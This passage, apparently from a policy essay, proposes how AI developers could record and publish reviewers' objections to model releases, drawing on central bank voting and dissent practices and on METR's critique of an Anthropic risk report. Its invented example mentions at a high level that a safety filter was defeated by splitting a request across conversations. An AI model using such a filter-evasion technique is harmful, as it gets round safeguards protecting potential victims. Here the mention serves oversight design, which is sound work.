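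A single three-year term would mean that OpenAI's advisers no longer needed an executive to renew them every year. The company could add a severance agreement that let a member dismissed without cause keep part of the salary and stock they would otherwise lose. If this cut the loss from dismissal from 500 units to 200, a 2 percent risk of dismissal would mean an expected loss of 4 units instead of 10, and the reviewer in the example would speak. But the company might then be stuck with a poor reviewer, or with one whose knowledge had gone out of date. A member whose three-year term ended in December 2026 would have been appointed when GPT-4 was the best model anyone could use.

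The evidence from central banks does not clearly show that outside members object more than employees, although one would expect them to because their careers do not depend on the company. Timothy Besley, Neil Meads and Paolo Surico studied the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, which includes both outsiders with short terms and Bank officials, and found no systematic difference in how the two groups voted. Kohn, commenting on the study, was not surprised, because the government had given all members the same clear objective, they all had the same staff information, and the Bank accepted dissent from insiders too. But he questioned the assumption that every member had the same forecast, which could have hidden one way in which outsiders differ.

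An AI company has no equally clear objective, so outsiders might make more difference there. But they would need access to confidential test results, and would know less than the staff about how the tests worked. They would not be very independent if the company could end their contract or cut off their access. Their lack of expertise may matter less than it seems to. Kohn argued that members need to understand the basic framework but do not all have to be specialists, and that specialists are not always the best at recognising what they don't know. However, he was describing people who had years to learn on the job, and an outsider who joined two weeks before a launch would not have that time.

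A developer could instead give a seat to a team, such as the group that looks for flaws in its safety arguments. The team would choose its representative, who would speak for colleagues who had examined the model together. This arrangement comes closest to the position of a Reserve Bank president, provided the team has enough staff and computing power to run its own tests. Dismissing the representative would be a less useful way to silence an objection, because the successor may hold the same view. But a team can suppress its own minority to present a common position, and management can reorganise the team. The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team shows how unclear a team's status can become. The board would have to approve any change to the team's budget and any decision to disband it.

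Paying a member independently of releases is hard. The company could pay a reviewer in cash instead of shares, but replacing stock that might rise by two-thirds in a few months is expensive, and good candidates might refuse those terms. A bonus for objecting would be worse, since it would reward false alarms. Share ownership matters most when the holder can stop a launch, so the company could limit cash-only pay to people with a veto and the directors above them. Anthropic already applies this principle one level above its directors, since members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company.

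A rotating duty to argue against the release makes objecting socially easier, because everyone knows that the critic was assigned the role and that someone else will have it next time. It takes a few days' work per release and guarantees a written challenge even when all the members would prefer to keep quiet. As with the critic in OpenAI's reviews of training runs, readers would not know whether the critic believed the objections. A nervous or inexperienced critic might also produce a weak case that made the release look safer than it was. The duty works better if every member, including the critic, also has to state a personal position, so that nobody can treat the assigned critique as a substitute for their own objection.

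If a developer would accept only two of these changes, the best pair is probably board-only removal with a written charge and reply, and a team seat with its own testing budget. The first reduces the risk to a member who dissents. The second gives the member information of their own to support a dissent, and on Kohn's account that is part of why the less protected group at the Fed dissents more. Neither requires the chief executive to give up the final decision.

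### Objections from people outside the group

These protections are too burdensome to give to hundreds of employees, so the sign-off group has to be small. The person with the strongest grounds for doubt may not be in it. An engineer who ran a test might know that the model behaved oddly in a way the summary left out, but have no chance to tell the people who approve the release.

A developer could let more people object to a release than can advise on it or approve it. Anyone who produced evidence for the decision, including outside testers such as METR, could enter an objection in the dissent record. To limit the number of objections, the right could cover only the evidence that the person worked on. A reviewer who had never seen the biology tests could still discuss them in a meeting but would not need a formal right to object to them.

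The engineer would still lack a fixed term or a protected seat. A member of the sign-off group could therefore present the objection under the member's own name, much as a Reserve Bank president presents work by the bank's economists. The engineer would decide whether to be named as well. The member might soften the point or misunderstand it, so the engineer should see the text before the group does. If no member will present the objection, the engineer should still be able to file it directly. Otherwise the members could keep an awkward objection out of the record by declining to present it.

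## Deciding what an objection should say

Once a developer has chosen who may object to a release, it has to decide what an objection should contain. Some central banks publish a signed paragraph from every member, while one publishes a collective account with no votes. The Bank of England and the Reserve Bank of Australia both changed their formats in 2025 and now disclose more than they used to.

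### Five ways to publish a disagreement

| Central bank | Votes | Reasons | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Open Market Committee | The tally and the name of each dissenter | A clause on what each dissenter preferred; other views mostly without names | Votes the same day, minutes after three weeks |
| Bank of England | The name and vote of every member | A signed paragraph from every member | With the decision |
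| Sweden's Riksbank | The name of each dissenter | A short reason for each dissent, then a full statement from every member | Dissents with the decision, statements about five working days later |
| Reserve Bank of Australia | The tally, without names | The majority's case and the minority's, without names | Tally the same day, minutes after two weeks |
| European Central Bank | None | A collective account, without names | About four weeks later |

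The Bank of England's format is the most detailed. Its nine-member Monetary Policy Committee already published each member's vote, and in November 2025 it added a paragraph of roughly 150 to 200 words from each member. In *Opening Remarks*, the Bank's governor, Bailey (2025), presented the additions as part of the Bank's response to a review by former Fed chair Ben Bernanke.

The first set of paragraphs, in the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025), shows a split within the majority that the vote alone would have hidden. The committee voted five to four to hold its rate. Four of the five in the majority were worried that inflation would persist. The fifth, Bailey, found the arguments for high inflation less convincing than those for low inflation, and voted to hold only to see whether the latest improvement would last. In December the committee cut the rate, again by five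 votes to four, with Bailey the only member to switch sides.

The paragraphs also cite lettered boxes in the Bank's published analysis, so readers can see members drawing different conclusions from the same evidence. Clare Lombardelli and Huw Pill used a box on changes in the labour market to argue for caution about cutting rates. Dave Ramsden, who voted for a cut, cited the same box but thought there was little evidence of the problem so far.

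Nine paragraphs take time to write and read, though, especially when most members agree. The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Market Participants Group meeting* (2025) record that people who work in financial markets reacted largely positively to the new communications. These people benefit from predicting the next vote, so their approval doesn't show whether the committee now makes better decisions.

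At the Riksbank, a member who opposes a decision enters a "reservation", which the FOMC would call a dissent. The Riksbank's *Voting by the Executive Board* explains that the press release gives the member's reasons briefly and that the minutes follow about five working days later. When Anna Seim opposed a cut to 1.75 percent in September 2025, *Policy-rate decision* (2025) covered her position in about sixty words. She wanted to leave the rate unchanged and signal some chance of a cut later in the year, because weak supply and a generous government budget meant that inflation "could surprise on the upside".

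That is short, but "could" is compatible with almost any outcome. Her full statement, in the Riksbank's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Meeting* (2025), is easier to check. She thought the economy would probably develop more like the high-inflation scenario in the bank's own report than like its main forecast. She also conceded that the majority might be right about the cut. Four months later, the Riksbank's *Minutes of the monetary policy meeting held on 28 January 2026* (2026) record that her concern had "subsided somewhat", partly because the Swedish krona had strengthened. By April inflation was down to 0.8 percent. Because the statements carry names, a reader can see when and why a member revised her forecast.

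Individual statements can replace discussion, however. The minutes record that there was "no ensuing discussion" after the five members spoke in September 2025. The board had already discussed the material at four earlier meetings, and staff had drafted a proposal they expected a majority to support. The minutes therefore contain five finished positions and very little of the argument that produced them.

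The Reserve Bank of Australia publishes how many board members voted each way, but not their names. It released its first tally in July 2025, when the board voted six to three to leave rates unchanged, according to its *Statement by the Monetary Policy Board*. Its *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Board Meeting* (2025) set out both the case for holding and the case for cutting at some length. A review of the bank had recommended this compromise. The reviewers argued, in passages quoted in The Adviser's *RBA publishes monetary policy board voting*, that a tally shows outsiders how close a decision was, whereas publishing names could stifle frank discussion and expose members to lobbying.

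There are 84 ways to pick three dissenters from nine members, so the tally hides their identities fairly well. A single dissenter would have been one of only nine candidates. People still guess how members voted; one analyst, in a note reposted by Action Forex, thought it unlikely that the board's outside members had all voted one way and its three officials the other. A tally also doesn't show whether the same three people object every time, and the minutes don't show whether all three had the same reasons.

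The European Central Bank does not publish its Governing Council's votes. The council includes the heads of the national central banks of every euro country, and secrecy makes it harder for their governments to pressure them. The published accounts of its meetings report minority arguments, but readers have to judge how close a decision was from phrases such as "some members".

The Riksbank's practice of pairing a short, named dissent with a longer statement seems the best starting point for a sign-off group. The main advantage of the Bank of England's approach is that members of the majority can express doubts too. A developer could get most of that benefit by asking everyone for a position but asking for a written explanation only from those who object or have a reservation. Whether anyone outside the company should see the names is a separate decision.

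### Approve, reserve, object or abstain

A reviewer should be able to approve, approve with a reservation, object, or abstain. NASA gives engineers who disagree a similar choice between supporting a decision anyway and taking the matter further. Reviewers will have the most trouble telling a reservation from an objection, so it helps to ask whether they would release the model today on the proposed terms. A reviewer who says yes but is worried about the filters has a reservation. One who says yes only if the filters are fixed first is objecting, unless the fix is already one of the terms.

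In January 2026, Per Jansson, a deputy governor of the Riksbank, had to choose between dissenting and recording a reservation. He supported leaving the interest rate unchanged but thought the bank might soon have to cut it, which did not fit its message that the rate would stay put for some time. He considered formally dissenting from that message but decided not to, because the bank had made no new forecast for him to oppose and he thought a dissent would make his position no clearer than his statement already had. He did say that he was waiting for the January inflation figure and might vote for a cut on 18 March. In the terms used for a release, he approved with a reservation and gave his colleagues a date for revisiting it.

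Members should abstain only when they are in no position to judge, because of a conflict of interest, a lack of expertise or too little time with the evidence. A member who has read everything and thinks the tests are too weak to justify release has reached a judgement, and should object rather than abstain. Members should have to give a reason for abstaining, since three abstentions for lack of time would suggest that the company is rushing the review.

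Reviewers who only advise need these choices as much as those who vote. Under Sweden's general law on official decisions, *Förvaltningslag* (Svensk författningssamling, 2017), people who take part in the final handling of a case without deciding it always have the right to record a dissent. Most AI sign-off groups have roughly the same role.

### Objecting to the release, its conditions or its justification

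The form should record objections to the release, its conditions and the published justification separately. The FOMC looked more divided over the interest rate in April 2026 than it was because members cast a single vote on both the rate and the accompanying statement.

METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows why reviewers need a separate question about the justification for a conclusion. The report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with that conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it. METR based its agreement on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. If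 Anthropic had asked only whether METR agreed that the risk was very low, METR would have said yes, and its answer would have left out its criticism of the evidence.

METR avoided this by picking out five claims and grading its agreement with each claim separately from the reasoning behind it. It agreed with two of the claims but found significant problems in the arguments for them. A sign-off group could do the same for the few claims a release depends on.

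Riksbank members make a similar distinction aloud. In the *Minutes of the monetary policy meeting held on 16 June 2026* (2026), Jansson supports the interest rate decision but points out that staff had finished the forecast for future rates on 11 June, before news of a possible peace agreement between the United States and Iran. He thinks the difference is small. A reviewer at an AI company might have a more serious complaint of the same kind if the safety report described tests on an earlier version of the model.

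### Counting silence separately

Anthropic's Risk Report relied heavily on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

Five of the 16 had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". When Anthropic contacted them, four said the chance was below 50 percent, and the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different" and included them among those who thought the model fell short. METR described this as counting a missing response as a negative one. It restated the result as 15 participants putting the chance below 50 percent after follow-up and one not answering directly, and it expected Anthropic to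 correct the report.

One missing answer in 16 would hardly affect a claim that most staff thought the model fell short, but it is enough to undermine Anthropic's claim that nobody thought otherwise. The person's original answer had also pointed towards more risk, so it was particularly generous to treat their later silence as reassurance.

The Riksbank nevertheless counts a member who does not enter a reservation as having voted in favour, according to the bank's publication *The Executive Board*. This works reasonably well for five people who know the rule, have to take part in the decision and each make a statement for the minutes. But a silent reviewer at a developer might be on holiday, not have opened the files, or be afraid to answer. The dissent record should therefore have a separate line for positions the secretary has not received, and only the reviewer concerned should be able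 to change a missing position to an approval.

The survey had another fault that others could easily repeat. The lowest chance participants could choose was "below 50 percent", so Anthropic could have reported the same result if all 16 had thought there was a 40 percent chance. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 percent" or letting people write any percentage.

### Writing positions down before the discussion

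Members should write down their positions before they meet, and a secretary should reveal them all at once. The decider should not express a preference until then. Otherwise the first or most senior speaker can influence the rest, and nobody will know what the others would have said on their own.

The record should keep a person's first position as well as their final one. METR could examine the follow-ups to Anthropic's survey because the company had disclosed that five people first answered differently. METR found no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. People should change their minds when they learn something, and a sentence in the record about what they learned is enough to distinguish that from giving in to pressure.

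People may defend whatever they wrote first. The form can reduce this risk by calling the first position provisional and asking for a new one afterwards, so that members can change their position without having to retract anything. The questions should also be neutral. Anthropic's survey asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", and METR thought this wording might have nudged people towards lower estimates.

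The final position needs a deadline too. Swedish law requires people to register a dissent before the authority sends out its decision or makes it available to outsiders. A developer could close the entry just before launch and date anything members add later, so that nobody could join the objectors after something had gone wrong.

### What an entry should contain

An objection should begin with the claim it disputes, preferably a sentence copied from the safety report. "I'm worried about cyber risk" is too vague for the decider to answer. The member should then cite the evidence, as members do at the Bank of England when they refer to a lettered box. The evidence may be a test result or the fact that nobody ran a particular test.

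The member should then state the harm they expect, with a threshold and a date, and give two probabilities for it, one for the release as proposed and one for their preferred alternative. Suppose a member puts the chance of a serious attack at 4 percent after a full release and 3.5 percent after a limited one. That member is mostly worried about the model itself, and limiting the release would do little to help. If the second figure were 1 percent, the form of the release would matter a great deal.

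Serious harms are rare, so the entry should also name a more common early sign. Suppose one reviewer puts the chance of a serious attack at 4 percent per release and another puts it at 1 percent. Over 20 similar releases, they would expect 0.8 and 0.2 attacks, and the company would probably never learn who was better calibrated. If they also put the chance that outsiders will get past the filters at 35 and 10 percent, they would expect seven cases and two, a difference people could notice within a few years.

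The last fields are the preferred alternative, what would change the member's mind, and a review date. Seim's short dissent included an alternative, and Jansson's statement included the data he was waiting for and the next meeting date. Neither gave a probability, and central bankers rarely do.

Filling in all of this might take an hour or two, which will deter some people. A member with a hunch may also be unable to give an honest probability. Only the position, the disputed claim and the preferred alternative should therefore be required, and members should be allowed to answer the probability question with "I can't estimate this".

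### An invented entry for a group of nine

Suppose a developer wants to release a model to all its paying customers on 14 January 2027, with a filter that blocks help with cyberattacks. Before the discussion, five of the nine members of the sign-off group approve, two approve with a reservation, one objects, and one has not sent a position. Afterwards, seven approve, one approves with a reservation, and one objects. The secretary notes that one member dropped a reservation about untested languages after the evaluators supplied the results, and that the member who had not sent a position read the evidence and approved.

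The two members who still have doubts, Garside and Vold, write the following:

| Field | Garside: approves with a reservation | Vold: objects |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The conditions | The release, and one sentence of the safety report |
| Claim disputed | "Staff can stop a misuse campaign within 24 hours of detecting it." | "The filter prevents unskilled users from obtaining working attack code." |
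| Evidence | The response team does not work at weekends. In a December drill, a Saturday alert waited 41 hours. | Four testers attacked the filter for ten days. None of them split a request across several conversations, which defeated the previous model's filter. |
| Harm and probability | A campaign continues for more than 24 hours after detection, by 15 March: 20% | Attackers use the model to cause at least $100 million of damage by 14 July: 4% as proposed, 1% under the alternative |
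| Early sign | Another weekend alert waits more than 12 hours by 1 February: 50% | An outsider publishes a reusable way round the filter by 15 March: 35% as proposed, 10% under the alternative |
| Preferred alternative | Release on time and add weekend cover by 1 February | Release to 200 vetted customers for 30 days while a second team tests the filter |
| What would change the member's mind | Without weekend cover by 1 February, Garside would switch off the model's cyber functions | If six new testers split requests for 15 days and found no reusable way through, Vold would approve |
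| Review | 1 February and 15 March | 15 March and 14 July |

The secretary also asks the other eight members how likely Vold's early sign is to appear if the release goes ahead as proposed. Their estimates range from 5 to 20 percent, with a median of 10. The group can now see that Vold's estimate is well outside that range, and that even some members who approved think there is a fair chance that the filter will fail.

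The decider can also estimate what Vold's alternative might be worth. It would reduce the chance of a very damaging attack by 3 percentage points. Vold's estimate puts the damage from such an attack at $100 million or more, so the reduction would be worth at least $3 million. A month of restricted sales could cost the company more than that, but most of the damage from an attack would fall on people outside the company. The decider might reasonably overrule Vold, and would understand the objection they were overruling. They could also act on part of it by delaying for a few days while testers try splitting their requests.

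Now suppose the secretary had written this instead:

> Members broadly supported the release. One or two had some concerns about the cyber safeguards and felt that further testing could be valuable. The team will continue to monitor the situation.

The shortened entry replaces Vold's name with "one or two", and a reader can't tell that anybody opposed the release. It also omits the proposal to start with 200 customers, so nobody will ask later whether that would have been worth the delay. If an outsider publishes a way round the filter in February, Vold can claim to have predicted it and the decider can claim to have been monitoring the situation. If nothing happens, neither will have made a claim that proved wrong. With the full entry, somebody who has never met Vold could check the prediction on 15 March.

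## Deciding who reads the record, and when

A reviewer like Vold might word an objection differently for the chief executive than for journalists. When people expect outsiders to read what they say, they may prepare more carefully, which economists call the discipline effect, but they may also disagree less, which is the conformity effect. A developer wants the first effect without the second, and the best evidence on whether that is possible comes from 1993, when FOMC members learned that outsiders would read what they said.

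### The transcripts members did not know about

From the mid-1970s, Fed staff taped FOMC meetings and typed up the tapes to help them write the minutes. They later recorded over the tapes but kept a copy of each transcript. Members believed that no full account survived. According to *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018), most members learned of the transcripts in a conference call on 15 October 1993. At the time, Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy and about leaks to the markets, was pressing the Fed to disclose more.

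Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, had told Congress he feared that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". But the Fed soon agreed to publish its old transcripts after five years, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings. Hansen and colleagues date the change from November 1993, because from then on members could expect outsiders to read their words eventually.

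Researchers can rarely compare private and public discussion, because private discussion seldom leaves a record. Here the old transcripts recorded people who thought they were speaking in private, and many of them went on speaking after they knew otherwise. The committee had not asked for the change and most members did not expect it, so it was probably not a response to how their discussions were going.

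Other things changed at about the same time, though:

- The Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interjections.
- It began issuing public statements after its meetings in February 1994.
- President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds.
- The economist John Taylor published a formula for setting interest rates in 1993, which may have made discussions at every central bank more technical.
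- The economy had been in recession for part of the earlier period and grew steadily in the later one.

A few members had also heard about the transcripts earlier. When Hansen and colleagues left out four of these members, most of the estimated effects grew.

### Less disagreement after 1993

Meade and Stasavage were the first to use the change to study dissent. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) examined 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and found that members became less willing to disagree aloud with Greenspan's proposal. A working paper with the same title (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reports the effect for both the interest rate and the "bias" about future rate changes.

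*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) counts voting members' disagreements about the rate in the same data, leaving out 1993. The figures for presidents here are the total minus the figures for governors.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 325 | 320 | −2% |
| Disagreed aloud | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| Governors who disagreed aloud | 17 | 5 | −71% |
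| Presidents who disagreed aloud | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Voted no | 35 | 13 | −63% |
| Disagreed aloud but voted yes | 27 | 16 | −41% |

Voiced disagreement therefore fell from about 15 percent of votes to 8 percent. The error in Meade's original article does not seem to affect these counts. Over both periods combined, the rate is 11.6 percent, close to her corrected figure of 11.8 percent.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) also finds a fall over a much longer period, using 5,570 policy recommendations from 1970 to 2008. Governors disagreed with the chair 29 percent of the time before they knew about the transcripts. Once they knew, they were about 10 percentage points less likely to disagree, and presidents were about 4 points less likely, after adjustment for the staff's economic forecasts and members' backgrounds.

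The disagreement recorded in the minutes halved, but Ortiz and Rodrigo could not detect any change in what it implied about future growth. This is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests members did not hold back only their most informative objections. However, a moderate change would be easy to miss in growth figures for one country.

It is much less reassuring for a sign-off group, because a developer that loses half its objections may lose the only one about a particular hole in a filter. A forecaster who uses disagreement as a general signal can still learn which way the economy is heading from the half that remains.

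### More preparation, fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues studied how the discussion itself had changed. They compared the four years before and after the change, following the 19 members who were serving when it happened. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used an algorithm that sorts vocabulary into topics to measure what each member talked about.

In the second round of discussion, on policy, the average member spoke 30 percent more words but made 16 percent fewer statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions. Members also used numbers 45 percent more in that round and 53 percent more in the first. They seem to have replaced some of their conversation with prepared speeches.

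Because so much else had changed, Hansen and colleagues also compared people at the same meeting. Newcomers have more of their reputation still to make, so publicity should affect them more. The researchers estimated how differently a newcomer and a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed responded to the change, as a share of the average before 1993:

- The newcomer's use of numbers in the first round rose by 48 percent relative to the veteran's.
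- In the second round, the newcomer's questions fell by 52 percent and statements by 34 percent relative to the veteran's.
- The newcomer's estimated probability of not voicing dissent rose by 3.5 percent relative to the veteran's.

Even so, newcomers became more influential. The topics they raised better predicted what Greenspan and the others talked about later, so Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation probably outweighed conformity.

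That conclusion needs some caution. People can influence what their colleagues discuss without being right. When the researchers tested a false date for the change, October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers appeared to rise by 47.5 percent, almost exactly as much as after the real change, although this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When they replaced their algorithm's measure of disagreement with Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded one, they no longer found a statistically significant difference between newcomers and veterans. The evidence is stronger for an overall fall in disagreement than for the claim that newcomers drove it.

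### What happened to the missing disagreement

These researchers broadly agree that members disagreed less after 1993, but they explain it differently. Meade and Stasavage think publicity made members more reluctant to voice dissent. Swank and colleagues think the real debate moved to private conversations before the meeting, as Greenspan had predicted.

Some evidence suggests that debate moved out of the FOMC meeting. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, described the Board's own meeting the day before the FOMC as a "much truer give-and-take" than the prepared presentations that followed. Reserve Bank presidents did not take part, which could explain why voiced disagreement fell so much more among governors than among presidents. But Meyer was not there before 1993, so he cannot say whether such conversations were rarer then. Swank and colleagues also expected speech and votes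 to converge, yet the share of people who disagreed aloud and then voted yes barely changed, from 56 to 59 percent. Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they left the governors out.

Iaryczower and colleagues are more optimistic about transparency. They modelled how members balance their information, policy leanings and reputation, and estimated that transparency led members to recommend the right policy more often overall, with better recommendations in recessions and worse ones in booms. On their account, members who wanted to look competent and impartial set aside some of their usual bias towards high or low rates, so part of the lost disagreement was not worth keeping. But they inferred the "right" policy from their model and did not observe it directly. They also doubt that extra preparation matters much, because FOMC members already have large staffs.

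The two groups also disagree about who cares most about reputation. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the typical governor does, while Hansen and colleagues suggest that presidents respond more because they answer to their own boards as well.

A developer can take precautions without settling any of this. If it collects written positions before anyone meets, it will record some objections that would otherwise be voiced only in private. It could also keep only the written positions and replies, and not transcribe the discussion. The Bank of England does something similar, much as Warsh advised. Hansen and colleagues report that in 2015 it committed to publishing transcripts, with an eight-year delay, of only the second day of its meetings, when members read from prepared scripts.

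Publicity has not eliminated disagreement at the Fed, either. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (Peskoff, Wachspress et al., 2024) used a language model to classify what speakers said at meetings from 1994 to 2016, when everyone knew that transcripts would come out. In 82 percent of the transcripts, at least one speaker leaned towards tighter policy and at least one towards easier policy. Only 47 percent of the same-day statements contained sentences leaning each way. A mix of leanings is a weaker form of disagreement than an objection to the decision, but members clearly still differed on the record. One of them, Daniel Tarullo, explained in 2016 that he had abstained instead of dissenting because it was important "to project an ability to agree".

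### Why experts want to look united

Bauke Visser and Otto Swank developed a theory of why experts might feel as Tarullo did, and their 2006 paper with Job Swank applies it to the FOMC. In the theory, three experts make a decision together. Each is either competent, and reads the situation correctly, or incompetent, and guesses. None of them knows whether they are competent. Outsiders never find out whether the decision was right, so they judge the experts by what they can see. Competent experts always agree, so outsiders who see a split know that at least one expert is guessing.

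Suppose outsiders start by giving each expert a 50 percent chance of being competent, and that the two possible situations are equally likely. If they see how the experts split, Bayes' rule gives these new estimates:

| What outsiders see | Chance that the objector is competent | Chance that each of the others is competent |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | No objector | 64% |
| Two against one, with names | 17% | 50% |
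| Two against one, without names | 39% | 39% |

A visible split hurts everyone involved, so even the majority has a reason to want the objector to keep quiet. Leaving out the names roughly halves the objector's loss but nearly doubles the loss for each of the others, from 14 points to 25. If a developer publishes an anonymous tally, reviewers might therefore be less afraid to object, but their colleagues might be more eager to talk them out of it.

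Secrecy does not solve the problem in this model. If a bold decision normally requires everyone to be convinced, outsiders will take such a decision as a sign that the members agree, and members who care about their reputation may choose the bold option too readily. Similarly, a group known to approve launches only when all its members are confident could approve one because doing so would make them appear to agree.

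The assumption that outsiders never learn who was right fits AI releases fairly well, because the harms that most worry a sign-off group are rare. It is less realistic to assume that experts do not know their own ability. Gilat Levy studied experts who do, and according to Hansen and colleagues she found the opposite effect, with publicity making members take contrarian positions more often. A famous researcher in a sign-off group might object too much, while a new researcher might object too little.

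Andrea Prat, in a 2005 paper that Swank and colleagues describe, showed that outsiders always benefit from seeing how an expert's decision turned out but may lose from seeing the decision itself. Suppose everyone expects a competent reviewer to approve a model that resembles the last one. A reviewer who privately doubts the model's filter may approve it anyway, because an objection would look foolish at the time. If outsiders could see only whether the filter worked, the reviewer would have more reason to act on the doubt.

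A written reason exposes a reviewer to judgment even more than a vote does, because readers can compare it with what they expect an able person to write. It therefore seems sensible for a developer to tell the public fairly soon whether the early signs that reviewers named had appeared, and to publish the reviewers' reasoning later.

### Five readers of a release record

Different readers need different information at different times. The disclosure lag is the time between the decision and when a given reader may see the record. The lags below are suggestions, because the Fed's experience covers only one change to one lag for one kind of reader.

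| Reader | Lag | Names | What the developer gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | None; reads before deciding | Yes | The decider can question the objector and change the release | Reviewers soften criticism of someone who controls their careers |
| Board | None for objections; a month for the rest | Yes | Directors can stop the release | The decider presses people to withdraw objections |
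| Staff | A month after launch | Only with the author's consent | People who ran the tests can correct mistakes | Leaks, and guesses about who objected |
| Regulator or outside reviewer | None | Roles, with names on request | Somebody outside the company can check the decision | Reviewers write more defensively |
| Public | Three months for the tally and results; about nine for the reasons | No | Accountability, and lessons for other developers | A united front, and useful details for attackers and rivals |

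We can learn little from the studies of 1993 about how dissent changes when the decider reads the record, because members had always disagreed in front of Greenspan. The change that year was that outsiders would read about their disagreements years later. Employees have more to fear from a reader inside the company than from one outside it. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, observed that "a young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed" tended to oppose the governors more moderately, even though Fed presidents had five-year terms.

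Rules about who can remove a reviewer would probably protect reviewers better than hiding their names from the decider. In a group of nine, the subject of an objection will often identify its author, and the decider also needs to ask the author questions.

The board should receive each objection when the decision-maker does, in the author's own words, and at least two working days before launch. The secretary should send it automatically, so that nobody has to decide whether it deserves the directors' attention. A chief executive who dislikes this scrutiny may press people to change their minds, but the board can see when someone's final position differs from their first. Reservations can wait for a monthly file, because directors may stop reading if they receive each one immediately.

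Staff are the readers most likely to notice when an objection, or the reply to it, rests on a misread test result. They will also decide whether to raise their own concerns partly by looking at what happened to earlier ones. Delaying staff access by a month keeps the argument from spreading through the company during a launch. The developer should assume that the version staff read will leak, and leave out anything that would do serious damage if it became public.

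A regulator with the authority to do so can read the record on the day of the decision and compare it with records from other companies. Where no regulator has that authority, an outside evaluator such as METR could do the same under a confidentiality agreement. These readers need to know the objector's role, such as running the cybersecurity tests, but usually not the objector's name. The main danger is that company lawyers will start rewriting the entries, so members should file their positions before any lawyer reviews them, and the secretary should keep the originals.

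Publication has the clearest drawbacks. Iaryczower and colleagues found that after 1993 Reserve Bank presidents responded more to unemployment in their own districts, arguing for lower rates when it was high compared with the rest of the country. The presidents may have been speaking partly to people at home. A reviewer who expects the public to read an objection might write it for a future employer or for friends who campaign on AI safety. This is another reason to leave names out.

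Naming people does not always suppress dissent. At the Bank of England, which records every vote by name, Meade reports that members dissented 17 percent of the time over several years from mid-1998, more than twice the rate at the FOMC in her data. But the Bank's committee accepts dissent as normal, and unlike a developer's reviewers, its members do not work for a company trying to sell the product under review. A developer could begin by recording dissent without names and let reviewers add their own later.

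### Trade secrets, misuse and markets

An objection may describe how the company trained a model, what an unreleased system can do, or how to get past a safeguard. Vold's evidence about split requests, for example, would help an attacker. The public version could report that testers had not tried a method that had worked before, and keep Vold's probabilities and preferred alternative unchanged.

Redaction is easier if members write sensitive evidence in a separate field. The board and any regulator would read the full entry, and staff and the public would read it without that field. Someone other than the decider should approve each deletion, because the decider might call a sentence a trade secret when it is only embarrassing. The board or an outside reviewer could compare the two versions.

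Commercial details usually become less sensitive as rivals catch up, so a fixed delay suits them. But a description of how to misuse a model can help an attacker long after the company has retired that model, if the next one has the same weakness. The delay for misuse details should therefore start when the company fixes the weakness, which may never happen for a model with published weights.

It is unclear whether investors react to hidden dissent at the Fed, but they could react strongly to news that a company's own reviewer thought its main product unsafe. Publishing a tally for every release would probably help, since a single objection would alarm investors less if they knew objections were routine. If staff learn about a serious objection two months before investors do, the company has to stop them from trading on it.

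### Whether a delayed record comes too late

One objection to any delay in publication is that the model may have been replaced before anyone reads the dissent. If a developer replaces its main model every four months, a five-year lag would publish each dissent 15 models late, and even a nine-month lag would publish it two models late. By then, outsiders could not use the record to avoid the model or to demand that the company withdraw it.

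The usual reply is that the board and a regulator can read everything at once and could stop a release. This seems right, but it depends on their being willing to act. Suppose the directors receive Vold's objection two days before launch and do nothing. If the record is never published, nobody outside will know that they had the chance to act. Publishing it nine months later would be too late to affect that release, but soon enough for people to question the same directors about it.

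Objections to one model also often apply to later ones. A developer may use the same filter, tests and method of estimating risk for several releases. Vold's complaint about the testers would matter just as much for the next model if the company rehired them with the same instructions.

Because the Fed's transcripts were published with a five-year lag, the first meeting at which all members knew about them would not become public until at least late 1998. Both main studies stop in 1997, so every change they measured, good or bad, happened before any outsider had read one of the new transcripts. People respond to the prospect of being read, so a delayed record could improve preparation from the first AI release it covers.

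Delaying publication does not keep people candid. The Fed's five-year delay did not prevent a large fall in disagreement, and a delay of three to nine months will probably offer less protection. If a developer waited five years, the record would lose most of its value to outsiders, and reviewers might still hold back. The developer would do better to publish within a year and protect reviewers by removing names and sensitive evidence, although the case for anonymity rests more on theory than on anything the Fed has tried.

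None of this helps once a developer has published a model's weights, because it cannot recall them. Before such a release, the board and any outside reviewer should have more than two days to read the record, perhaps two weeks, and the developer should not publish the weights until they have replied.

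## Legal risks and protections for a written objection

A developer can choose when its directors, staff and the public read an objection, but it cannot stop a court from reading it. If a model causes serious harm, lawyers for the injured people will ask for every document about its release. The developer's own lawyers will worry a great deal about this, and may advise staff to write down as little as possible. FOMC members have little reason to worry, because people who lose money on an interest rate decision have almost no way to sue over it.

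### How an objection becomes evidence

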